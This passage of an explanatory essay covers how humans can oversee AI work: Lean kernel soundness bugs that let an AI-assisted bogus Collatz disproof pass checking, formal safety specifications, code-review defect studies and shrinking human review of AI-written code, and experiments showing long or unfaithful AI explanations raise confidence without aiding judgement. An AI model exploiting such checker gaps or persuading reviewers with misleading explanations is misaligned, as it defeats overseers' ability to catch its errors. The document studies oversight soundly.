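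Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result covers all possible texts, so a specialist can still compare one particular paper with its code. But the specialist then has to read both, which takes up most of the time that machine checking was supposed to save.

### What if the kernel is wrong?

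On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with the help of AI. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Lean's kernel and nanoda, a separate proof checker, both accepted the disproof, but *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that it was invalid.

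Lean lets users define new kinds of object from old ones. When one definition appeared inside another in a certain way, the kernel discarded part of it without checking that part. Someone could hide a badly formed expression there and use it to prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Nanoda did check the discarded part, but a separate bug made it accept the expression in Kumar's file. Nanoda's developer had fixed that bug a week before the Lean bug was reported, so an up-to-date copy would have caught the error.

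More bugs followed. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), the release notes for August, lists five definite soundness bugs, which could let the kernel accept a false theorem. Two of them could get past comparator unless the user also ran an outside checker. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) adds three more in September. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported all three after finding them with the company's internal models. An author would be very unlikely to trigger any of these three by accident, because each needs an input built for the purpose.

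Length does not explain why people had missed these bugs. In a discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), the mathematician Floris van Doorn guessed that Lean's kernel had about 20,000 lines of code, though he wasn't sure. At 300 lines an hour, a person could read that in about 67 hours. People had years to do so but overlooked bugs that AI models found in weeks.

Lawrence Paulson, who helped to create Isabelle, argues in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that systems like Lean put too much in the kernel because they store complete proofs. Older systems let only a few trusted functions create theorems, so they don't need to store the proofs. He also wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

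Two days later de Moura, who created Lean, reported that nanoda had caught every kernel bug in a further batch found with OpenAI's help. However, nanoda has since accepted a bogus proof based on one of September's three bugs. Independent checkers clearly help, but they can share mistakes. Lean4lean had the Collatz bug too, because its author had copied that part of the official kernel's design. One clear advantage of stored proofs is that people could check the Riemann export without running any of Alpöge's code.

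Lean's developers responded by proving a checker correct. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes this checker, con-leche, which Claude wrote under Breitner's close supervision. It comes with a proof that whatever it accepts can be interpreted as true statements about sets. A contradiction has no such interpretation, so con-leche can never accept one. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that it also runs faster than the official kernel.

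This is somewhat circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is correct. Claude also wrote con-leche and much of the Riemann proof. But this would cause harm only if con-leche's correctness proof relied on a kernel bug, and anyone can run that proof through other checkers. The correctness proof also assumes that set theory is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians do.

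A correct algorithm can still give wrong answers if the compiler that turns it into a working program has a bug. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, another programming language, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same method. The same compiler bug is very unlikely to affect both.

The software around the kernel can mislead people too. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows a short, nonsensical proof beside the blue ticks that normally mean Lean has checked a theorem. The fault was in a function that cuts up text, and it affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, the version Sutherland used to compile the Riemann proof. Successful compilation alone would have been weaker evidence than it seemed, so it matters that checkers written in other languages accepted the export.

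After all these checks, people still have to trust that comparator and its sandbox work, that no single bug affects every checker, and that the formal statement means what they think it means. Engineers can reduce the risk from bugs by adding more checkers, but that doesn't reduce the risk of misunderstanding the statement, because every checker starts from the same one.

### Could anyone write a formal statement of "safe"?

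A proof about the hospital's decision tree could begin with a one-line specification: no patient with chest pain is ever rated low-risk. A program could follow every branch such a patient might take and check the score at the end. This would take less than a second and settle the question that the nurse could not.

But the proof would cover only what staff enter in the form. If a patient calls the pain indigestion and nobody ticks "chest pain", the patient may get a low score and the theorem will still be true. To prove that no patient comes to harm while waiting, someone would also have to describe mathematically how patients report symptoms, how their conditions develop and how staff respond to the scores.

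In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed doing this for AI systems in general. Their plan has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The proof might only show that the probability of harm is below some limit.

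A proof covers every situation the world model allows, while tests cover only those someone thought to try. Overseers would not have to read the network or trust the AI that found the proof, just as mathematicians don't have to trust a tactic. The assumptions would also be written down, so other people could dispute them.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, likes formal verification but thinks its supporters expect too much of it. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), he argued that even a small model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools. Simplifying the arithmetic by treating numbers as exact doesn't help, because computers round their numbers and the proof may not hold for the real network.

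That objection has lost some of its force since 2024. The seL4 proof took years of work, while Axiom's agents wrote more than 200 times as many lines in 24 days. The projects are too different for an exact comparison, but writing proofs is clearly a much smaller obstacle than it was. Engineers may also be able to have the network write an ordinary program, then verify that program instead of the network. Hatfield-Dodds favours such programs where they work well but expects machine learning to remain better at many tasks, and the risks from those tasks would still need to be addressed.

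His objection to the world model has held up better. He says that requiring one only moves the problem, because someone then has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather people spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. His example is a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that machines for making DNA should have to prove that each sequence is safe for humans. Even with faster proof-writing, nobody can write the definitions needed to state "safe for humans" formally, because biologists don't know what much of our own genetic material does.

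Some useful specifications are short. An engineer can state precisely that an AI agent must never change files outside one folder, and the seL4 proofs show that people can verify guarantees of this sort. These guarantees limit what the agent can access, but they don't cover whether it gives good advice or writes honest reports inside the folder.

A specification for broader behaviour might run to thousands of lines, like the definitions behind the classification of finite simple groups. A wrong definition in the classification would probably have made the theorem false and blocked the proof. But a safety specification that leaves out some kind of harm is easier to satisfy than one that includes it, so a successful proof would not reveal the omission. Someone would have to find it by reading the specification.

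## How much code can a person review before defects get through?

There is little direct evidence on how well people find mistakes in a long specification, but plenty on how well they find them in code. In most software companies, a programmer who wants to change a program submits a pull request, which shows the old and new lines side by side, and a colleague reads the change before it becomes part of the program. Researchers can plant defects in such a change, ask people to review it and count how many of the defects they find.

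Programmers in these experiments missed defects in changes of every size. They missed about two in five of the defects in a change of 31 lines, and about two in three in a change of a few hundred lines. Length therefore matters, but the reasons are less obvious than they seem.

### The 200-line rule

Programmers often hear that they should review no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time. The advice comes from SmartBear, a vendor of code-review software, which studied about 2,500 reviews at Cisco in the 2000s. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews*, an article by the people who ran the study, reports that reviewers found far fewer defects per 1,000 lines when a change was longer than 200 lines. SmartBear says the rate is almost zero after 400. When reviewers read faster than 450 lines an hour, they found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases.

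SmartBear has an obvious interest in the subject, and the article leaves out the statistical methods. A bigger problem is that nobody knew how many defects the code contained. The number found per 1,000 lines falls if reviewers miss more defects, but also if long changes have fewer defects per line, which is likely when many of the lines are generated or moved from elsewhere. A reviewer who finds two defects in every change would have a rate of 20 per 1,000 lines on a 100-line change and 5 on a 400-line change.

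Google keeps its changes well below SmartBear's limit. In *Modern Code Review*, Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018) analysed the logs of about 9 million reviewed changes at the company. The median change modified 24 lines, and usually only one person reviewed it. They did not measure what share of defects the reviewers caught, so the study can't show that reviewing 24 lines at a time is better than reviewing 240. One of Google's first employees told the researchers that the company introduced review mainly to make programmers write code that others could understand, rather than to find defects.

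### Experiments with planted defects

*Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* (Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, 2019) reports an experiment with 50 programmers, 46 of them professionals. Each reviewed one small change and then two large ones to a text editor they had never worked on, taking as long as they liked. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the study's averages.

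| Change | Lines shown | Defects | Average found | Share found | Found per 1,000 lines | Lines read per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 31 | 3 | 1.76 | 59% | 57 | 220 |
| Large, new feature | 233 | 10 | 3.50 | 35% | 15 | 520 |
| Large, reorganised code | 490 | 9 | 3.16 | 35% | 6 | 1,230 |

People found 59% of the defects in the shortest change and 35% in the longest. Defects found per line, the measure SmartBear uses, fell about ninefold, mostly because the longest change had fewer defects per line. SmartBear's own figures could exaggerate the effect of length in the same way.

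Some planted defects were harder to find than others, so Baum and colleagues also compared one kind of mistake across changes. In the small change, a function expects a column's old position followed by its new one, but another piece of code passes them in the opposite order. Of the 50 reviewers, 38 noticed this mistake. The 490-line change contained two mistakes of the same kind. Of the 25 people who reviewed it as their first large change, only 9 found the one the study describes in most detail.

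The experiment doesn't show whether reviewers did worse because they had more to keep in mind, lost motivation or hurried. Hurrying looks plausible, since they went through the longest change more than five times as fast as the shortest. The formula for checking time (length ÷ reading rate) assumes a steady pace, which they didn't keep. Some of the extra speed was reasonable, because much of the longest change was moved code. Still, the time reviewers spent was the best predictor of how many defects they found.

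Forty-five of the participants also took a working-memory test, which had them remember letters while doing arithmetic. Their scores had almost no correlation with how many ordinary defects they found, but correlated modestly (0.24, where 1 is a perfect correlation) with how well they found defects that involve several parts of the code, such as the swapped positions. We would expect this if working memory limits how many parts a reader can compare at once.

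Baum and colleagues expected people to work faster if related pieces of code appeared next to each other. With the better order, the median reviewer found 10.1 defects an hour, compared with 7.0 for the worse order. But individual results varied so much that the difference could be due to chance, and 37 people dropped out during the large reviews.

A file's position can affect whether reviewers find a defect in it, even in a fairly short change. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) gave 106 participants a change with five files of 44 to 63 lines each. The first file contained one defect and the last contained a different one, and the two files were swapped for about half the participants.

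One defect concerned a shop's discounts. Customers at membership levels 2 to 4 should get 10% off, but the code checks whether the level is greater than 2, so level 2 customers get no discount. When the file with this defect came first, 34 of 56 people (61%) found it, compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when the file came last. The other defect made the program charge too much for shipping to the UK. 52% of people found that one in the first file and 43% in the last, a smaller gap that could easily be chance. On average, people had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Yet more than 70% of participants thought position had not affected whether they found either defect.

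Outside the laboratory, the pattern is weaker. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) examined 330,343 pull requests from 182 open-source projects and checked which files programmers later had to change when fixing a bug. They had to change 56.7% of files listed first and 61.5% of those listed thirtieth. This gap may not be due to tired reviewers, because review tools usually list files alphabetically and different kinds of file may tend to land in different positions. Pull requests with around ten files did best, while both very small and very large ones did worse.

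Each extra file in a pull request also reduced the odds that a given file received any comment by about 8.7%. At that rate, ten extra files would cut the odds by about 60%. But Rahman and colleagues found that files with more comments were no less likely to need a bug fix later. Comments may still help, since reviewers may comment most on the files that are hardest to get right, but a manager can't use the number of comments to judge how many defects the reviewers caught.

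### Why not use a formula for readability?

A line count gives a line of closing brackets the same weight as a difficult calculation. Researchers have therefore proposed many formulas for estimating how hard code is to understand. One of the oldest, cyclomatic complexity, measures how many branches the code has. Others use the length of lines, the depth of nesting or the words in variable names.

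Formulas like these measure only the text, not what the reader knows, so they can give a good score to code that people misunderstand. Suppose a line in the hospital's patient-sorting software marks a patient as having a fever if their temperature is above 100.4. The line is simple, but it is correct only if the temperature is in Fahrenheit, and the reader may have to look in another file to check the unit.

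Length can also make the formulas look better than they are. Longer code usually has more branches, more names and deeper nesting, so most measures rise with length. It also takes longer to read, even if every line is easy, so a formula can predict reading time just by tracking length. To show that a formula captures more than length, researchers have to compare pieces of similar length or adjust for length statistically.

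Baum and colleagues treated size and complexity together for this reason, but the longer of their two large changes was the less complex. The 490-line change had a total cyclomatic complexity of 57, and the 233-line change had 83. Reviewers found 35% of the defects in each. The shorter change's extra branches may have made it as hard to review as the longer one, but two changes with different defects are too few to tell.

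### Does splitting a change help?

If long changes are harder to review, splitting them up might help. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 12 professional developers and 16 graduate students. They first added features to a Pac-Man-style game to become familiar with it. They then reviewed about 100 lines of changes to seven files, which gave one enemy a new way of moving and reorganised the code that all the enemies shared. Half the participants reviewed both changes in one pull request, and half reviewed them in separate ones.

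The researchers had planted three defects, so each group of 14 people could have found 42. The group with a single pull request found 20 and the group with two found 17, a difference that could easily be chance. Both groups took around 14 minutes on average. The clearest benefit of splitting was fewer false alarms, with one instead of six. With only 28 people, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect on defects found. At 100 lines, the code may also have been too short to need splitting.

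A longer example shows how splitting a change can both help and hurt review. Suppose a 2,000-line change makes the hospital's software take fever into account, and contains 20 defects. Sixteen of them each lie within a few lines. For instance, a rule meant for patients aged 65 and over checks whether the patient is older than 65, so it leaves out 65-year-olds. The other four each involve two distant pieces of code. In one of them, a new form around line 300 records temperatures in Celsius, but the fever rule around line 1,300 uses a limit of 100.4, which is correct for Fahrenheit. Either piece could be correct on its own, but together they prevent the software from ever detecting a fever.

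In one version, one person reviews the whole 2,000-line change. In the other, ten people each review only 200 lines of it. The table uses the shares of defects found that Baum and colleagues measured, 35% for large changes and 59% for a small one. Both are probably too high here, because 2,000 lines is far more than their largest change and 200 is far more than their smallest.

| Type of defect | Present | Found when reviewed whole | Found in ten parts |
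|---|---|---|---|
| Inside one part | 16 | 5.6 | 9.4 |
| Between parts | 4 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 7.0 | 9.4 |

With splitting, reviewers find nearly four more defects of the first type, such as the wrong age limit, but nobody can find the temperature defect. On these assumptions, they find more defects overall with splitting unless over 41% of the defects lie between parts. In the two large changes that Baum and colleagues used, finding 5 of the 19 defects (26%) required knowledge of several parts. But the total can mislead, because some defects do much more harm than others. The temperature defect affects every patient with a fever, while the wrong age limit affects 65-year-olds.

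Having one person review all ten parts would help, since she might remember the Celsius form when she reaches the fever rule. If she wanted to be sure, she could compare every part with every other, but that makes 45 comparisons. At five minutes each, they would add almost four hours to the six hours and 40 minutes she needs to read the change at 300 lines an hour. Most of the parts probably have nothing to do with each other, so a list of what each part receives from the others would save her much of this work, provided the list is right.

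Where the code is divided also matters. If the form and the fever rule are in the same part, a single reviewer can find the temperature defect.

### What happened when AI wrote the code

All of these experiments used code from before AI-written code was common. Since then, the amount of code has grown much faster than the number of people available to read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer. The company reached that goal in the tenth month, and by then about 90% of its pull requests were labeled as AI-written.

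The number of pull requests more than tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. The median change also grew, from 35 lines to 61. Humans reviewed 89% of pull requests before and 68% after, while AI tools went from reviewing about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers wrote comments on about 39% of pull requests before and 21% after. In both periods, they approved about half without writing anything.

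Combined with the growth in volume, these shares imply that the number of changes with a human reviewer's comment rose by about two-thirds, while the number that no human reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved about twice as many as before without comment. People apparently had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review and had already reached it.

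When people did review AI-written changes, they don't seem to have been careless. A study by He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Changes labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first human review to a decision, but they did not go through more rounds of review. By contrast, Zhong and colleagues found 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code in a study of 278,790 review conversations, according to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026). The adjustments for author and size might explain the difference.

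*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in public projects on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, received no review. AI agents dominated the reviews that did take place, and the people who took part were often telling an agent what to do next rather than judging the code independently.

Studies like these count reviews, comments and approvals. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that they reveal little about how individual reviewers decide whether to trust an AI-written change. It also cites research linking an agent's description of its change to whether people engage with the change and accept it. A persuasive description could make reviewers less careful, but this link can't show whether it does.

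### Does a steady revert rate mean that review still works?

People at the company reviewed a smaller share of the code, but the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. Programmers can submit a revert to remove an earlier change that broke something. One might conclude that the human reviews that no longer took place had caught few defects.

The first difficulty is that this is a rate, while customers notice the number of failures. He et al. estimate that by April 2026, a typical developer who had adopted AI was producing 1.8 times as many pull requests as before and 1.4 times as many reverts. Reverts per pull request therefore fell even though the total number of reverts rose.

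A revert also needs someone to notice the defect and decide to undo the change. Roughly:

share of changes reverted = share with a serious defect × share of those that pass review × share of those that someone notices and undoes

Suppose 10% of changes have a serious defect, half of those pass review, and programmers notice and undo a fifth of the ones that pass. The revert rate is 1%. Now suppose review gets worse and 80% of the defective changes pass, but programmers notice and undo only an eighth of them. The revert rate is still 1%, but the share of changes that leave a serious defect in the program has risen from 4% to 7%. These numbers are invented, but the fraction of bad changes that programmers undo could fall for two reasons. People who read less of the code may be slower to recognise that something is wrong with it. And when AI can write a repair in minutes, programmers may prefer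 repairing a bad change to undoing it.

Bug fixes per developer at the company did grow 2.6 times, faster than pull requests as a whole, but He and colleagues could not tell whether these fixed old defects or new ones. They found that developers who submitted AI-written changes submitted more bug fixes in the following days, but these developers were busier overall and submitted more new features by almost the same margin.

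He and colleagues reasonably take the steady revert rate as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. If human reviewers had been catching many defects bad enough to revert, and nothing had replaced their reviews, reverts should have risen as review declined. The AI reviewers may have caught the same defects, or people may have skipped reviewing the safest changes.

Human reviewers may also never have caught many such defects. Rahman and colleagues cite a study in which 75% of the defects that reviewers found would have made the code harder to maintain without stopping it from working. If that was true here, less review would lead to code that programmers struggle to change a few years later, which would not show up in a revert rate.

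A company could copy the experiments to check whether its reviewers still catch defects. It could plant known defects in a sample of ordinary changes, count how many the reviewers report, and remove any they miss before release. This would be especially useful for silent approvals, because the company can't tell from its records whether the person who clicked "approve" had read the code.

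## How do people judge a model when its explanation gets longer?

People who use a trained model usually can't read the model itself the way code reviewers read a program, so they read an explanation of it, such as a list of rules, a table of weights or a paragraph from a chatbot. In experiments, longer explanations nearly always take people more time. Whether the extra length helps them judge the model depends on what it contains and how hard it is to check. Longer chatbot answers have made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

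### The time it takes to apply a rule

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, asked people about imaginary aliens so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants saw a short list of rules that supposedly came from a machine-learning system. One rule might be that an alien who is calm, or grumpy on a rainy day, wants dairy or vegetables. Participants worked out what the system would recommend for a particular alien, checked whether a given recommendation fitted the rules, and said whether the answer would change if one fact about the alien changed. Half the experiments were about food and half about medicines. The researchers recruited 900 people online but analysed only 367, mainly because the others failed the practice questions.

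Two of the experiments varied the length of the list from two lines to ten. Each extra line added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly. Two others varied the number of newly defined concepts, such as a name for a combination of weather and mood, and each new concept added about six seconds. Repeating the same terms in more of the rules made little difference.

People were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out each concept in full instead of naming it, though the researchers had expected names to save time. Each name appeared only twice after its definition, so participants had to look it up and, unlike a mathematician who has used the word "prime" for years, had little chance to get used to it.

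None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so participants probably took whatever extra time they needed. People made many more mistakes in pilot studies with a time limit, which may be closer to the situation of an overseer with a fixed working day. People also took roughly 9 to 21 seconds longer to say whether a changed fact would change the answer than to work out a recommendation, and they were wrong more often. Saying what would change is also the working test of whether someone understands a proof, and in this study, as with proofs, it was harder than following the steps.

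Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) compared three kinds of small model in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*. Participants followed step-by-step instructions to calculate the output of a decision tree, a neural network and a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. They then gave the output for a slightly different input, this time with no blanks for redoing the calculation. The researchers recruited 1,000 people and analysed the 930 who passed a simple addition test and said they had really tried. Every answer was yes or no, so guessing would be right about half the time.

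| Model | Right on first input | Right on changed input | Right on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

These scores overstate how many people worked out the answer. If everyone who failed to work it out guessed, then only about 54% of people worked out the tree's output on the first input, and about 20% worked out the network's. Lipton may still be right that a compact network can be more transparent than a deep tree, but the network would have to be very small. One of these networks had only 18 weights, and some people spent more than half an hour on a network.

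Slack and colleagues also counted the operations a computer performs to produce each output. In one tree, an answer five questions deep took 17 operations and one ten questions deep took 32. People took longer as the count rose. Their accuracy fell for decision trees but showed no clear trend for the other two models. People struggled with models that needed more than about 100 operations, but only neural networks were that large, so the difficulty may have come from the type of calculation rather than the number of steps.

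### Seeing more of the model

People often want an explanation so that they can tell when a model is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether explanations help people do this in four experiments with 3,800 people (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018). Participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a model that used either two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. Some could see the model's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw only its prediction. The predictions were the same for nearly every apartment, so differences in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

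In the first experiment, people who saw two weights were best at guessing what the model would predict, and people who saw eight were worst, worse even than people who saw none. But seeing the simple model did not make people follow it more closely on ordinary apartments, where they would have done better by copying its prediction.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high because it added the full amount for every bathroom. People who could see the model's weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with lower prices, gave the same result. Seeing only two weights was enough to make people correct less, and the number of features did not seem to matter much, so the effect was not simply due to length.

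The researchers suspected that the weights distracted people from the apartment itself. In the fourth experiment, they warned some participants that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Without the warning, people who saw the weights did worse again, but the warning essentially eliminated the difference. The difference also did not appear in the third experiment, in which people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model.

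Yet the weights were useful for finding faults. The researchers chose the odd apartments by noticing how much an extra bathroom raised the model's predicted price. An overseer looking for a model's mistakes may therefore get more from the same explanation than a buyer who only wants a price.

*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) also reports no evidence that the number of features affected people's ability to pick the more accurate model.

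Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) found in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* that fuller explanations helped. They played 17 people up to eight songs chosen by a music recommender and gave them explanations on paper. They varied the explanations' soundness (how truthfully each part described the system) and completeness (how much of the system the explanation covered). The soundest version described the recommender's real method, a vote among 100 decision trees, while the least sound described a single-question tree instead. The most complete versions added a flow chart of the whole process and listed 15 listeners with similar tastes instead of 5.

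The researchers scored people on how many correct and incorrect things they said about the recommender. Most people who received the middle version scored near the bottom, although the researchers had expected it to do best. Three of the four highest scores came from people who received the soundest and most complete version. Sound but incomplete explanations produced some of the worst scores, perhaps because people focused on the details of the decision trees and ignored the rest of the process. The three people who trusted their explanations least had all received complete but oversimplified ones.

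With only four or five people in each group, one unusual participant could have changed the result. Unlike in the other tasks, people had up to two hours to build a picture of the whole system. Only the most complete versions included the flow chart, so the benefit may have come from that page rather than from the extra information in general. Every participant had a sheet listing everything the recommender used, but each of them at some point thought it used information it didn't have, such as the tone of the singer's voice.

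A more recent study suggests that the order of the information matters. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 32 people read about the data behind a property-recommendation tool and then wrote a critique of it. Those who received a detailed explanation in steps wrote the best critiques. Giving the same details all at once did not consistently produce better critiques than a summary. But people preferred the summaries, so asking them which explanation they like is a poor way to choose one. Only about eight people saw each version, so the finding needs a larger test.

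### Long answers and confidence

Chatbots can make an explanation as long as the user likes, but the extra words may not add anything the user can check. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 179 people to estimate the chance that a chatbot's answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all much weaker than today's models. Depending on the model, the median length was 64 to 115 words for long explanations and 24 to 34 words for short ones. A third kind of response, about nine words long, gave the answer and how sure the chatbot was, but no reasons.

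In a study by Steyvers and colleagues, people were more confident in answers with long explanations than in answers with short ones, and least confident in answers without reasons. But length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this by the probability that someone rates a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference too small to mean much.

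Both figures are probably lower than they would be in ordinary use, because the researchers varied how certain the chatbots sounded regardless of how likely their answers were to be right. Another 122 people, who saw the chatbots' usual explanations, scored about 0.6. The models' internal probabilities scored about 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained information about the models' reliability that was missing from the explanations. The gap narrowed when the wording of the explanations matched these probabilities, with "I am not sure" used when the probability was low.

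Most participants didn't know enough about the subjects to check the reasoning. One question asked what two carts have in common just after they collide and stick together. The right answer is their velocity, but one short explanation gave the false reason that collisions conserve velocity. They conserve momentum, and a cart's velocity usually changes. A physicist would see the mistake at once, but most other people would take the sentence as another reason to believe the answer.

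In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged factual claims with the help of model-written explanations, retrieved passages or both. When they were wrong, their average confidence was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. People who took longer were hardly more accurate, whereas in code review the time people spent was the best predictor of how many defects they found. Extra time may help little if people spend it rereading a misleading explanation.

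Newer work has looked more at style than length. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared four explanation conditions on two prediction tasks and found no evidence that they substantially changed how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. This result doesn't show whether length still raises confidence with current models. Today's models are right more often, so believing a long answer is less risky on average, but the errors that remain may be harder for readers to spot.

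### When checking is worth the effort

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people who accept an AI's wrong answers have often chosen not to make the effort to check them. In their experiments, people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was wrong for one maze in five. Some people saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. If the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

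In the first study, which had 340 participants, highlighting the path made no difference to how often people accepted a wrong suggestion in mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares. In mazes of 50 by 50 squares, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the path was highlighted. Solving a maze that large takes a lot of effort, but tracing a highlighted line through it is still fairly easy.

The researchers also tried writing the same path as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right, up". The list is harder to check because people have to match every word to a square in the maze. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the explanation was easier to check and when they could earn more for a right answer. The written path has as many steps as the highlighted one, so the number of steps alone does not determine how hard an explanation is to check.

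The time a person spends to catch one error is roughly:

time per error caught = time per check ÷ (share of outputs that are wrong × share of those that a check catches)

Suppose the hospital's software gives the wrong score to one patient in 50, and a nurse who checks the explanation catches half of these errors. She has to make 100 checks, on average, to catch one. If each check takes two minutes, that is 3 hours and 20 minutes. If the explanation is ten times as long and each check takes 20 minutes, it is about 33 hours. If the software then improves and is wrong for only one patient in 500, catching one error takes about 333 hours. These numbers are invented, but they show why a sensible nurse with other patients might stop checking, even if the remaining errors are serious.

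Mazes are also an easy case, because anyone can see when a path goes through a wall. But if a chatbot's explanation is unfaithful, meaning it doesn't match how the model reached its answer, the text may contain no sign of this.

### The human window

The AI researcher Donald Michie considered both how much an explanation requires a person to remember and how much it requires them to work out. Van Emden and Vellino's *From Chinese Room to Human Window* connects his idea of a "human window" to the trade-off between storage and calculation in chess endgames.

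A simple example is the endgame of king and rook against king. There are at most 64 × 63 × 62 = 249,984 ways to place the three pieces, and a table could list the best move for each. A player could read any line without calculating anything, but nobody could memorise the whole table. At the other extreme, a player could learn only the rules of chess and search through every possible continuation, sometimes 16 moves deep, which is far too much to calculate. Chess books teach a method in between, in which the player uses the rook to shrink the area open to the enemy king. This method lies inside the human window because it takes about a page to explain and a beginner can apply it during a game.

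*Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) proposes a "cognitive window" with two limits. An explanation does harm if the rule it presents is too complex for people to learn, and it doesn't help if applying the rule takes as much mental effort as solving the problem from the basic rules of the game.

To measure how hard a rule is to learn, they count the different rules that someone could build from the same parts. For a rule with *n* clauses the number is

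*m*^*n* × *p*^((1+*j*)*n*)

where *m* is the number of templates for a clause, *p* the number of basic concepts and *j* the largest number of conditions in a clause. In their game, *m* was 4 and both *p* and *j* were 2, so every extra clause multiplies the number by 32. There are 1,024 possible rules with two clauses, about a million with four and about 34 billion with seven. To measure the effort of applying a rule, they add up the symbols a person has to handle along the way. Making a single move on a nine-square board comes to 34.

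The researchers tested the idea with noughts and crosses, disguised as a game about islands so that participants would not recognise it. A program learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves. The two-move rule is to pick a move that gives you two open pairs and leaves your opponent with none, because your opponent can then block only one of them. Of 58 online participants, half received explanations of the rules and half only learned which moves were right.

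A long explanation can be worse than none, even if it is correct. The explanation of the two-move rule helped people, while the explanation of the one-move rule made no difference, presumably because people can see a winning move without it. But people given the explanation of the three-move rule, which has seven clauses when written out, did worse than those who had only practised. Ai and colleagues think that these people learned part of the rule and were misled by it.

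The evidence for the exact limits is weaker. Three earlier experiments with ordinary noughts and crosses showed no consistent effect, and neither did a small group of students. The researchers also used participants' written answers from the same study to estimate how many clauses people could learn, so the limit fits the results partly because it was derived from them. Online participants rarely described more than two parts of the three-move rule, and students rarely described more than four.

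Michie also proposed a test for explanations that doesn't depend on their length. In 1988 he called a system an "ultra-strong" learner if it could make people better at a task by teaching them what it had learned. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends this as a central goal for AI systems that do research, because a language model can write a fluent explanation that doesn't reflect how it reached its conclusion. The test is useful because even a convincing explanation can fail it. But it measures what people learn about the task, not about the model, so an explanation could teach a nurse to sort patients well and still be wrong about how the software sorts them.

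### From dozens of terms to millions

The explanations in these experiments were tiny. The longest rule lists in Lage and colleagues' length experiments had ten rules, and the networks that were too hard for Slack's participants needed somewhat more than 100 operations. Mistral Large 4 uses 52 billion parameters on a task, about 500 million times that number.

At one second per line, reading a list of 50,000 rules to answer one question would take about 14 hours. People would instead search for the rule that seemed relevant, ask another program or accept the model's answer. Lage's participants could read the whole list, so the experiment measured how quickly they used it. With 50,000 rules, it matters more which parts people choose to read, and none of these experiments measured that.

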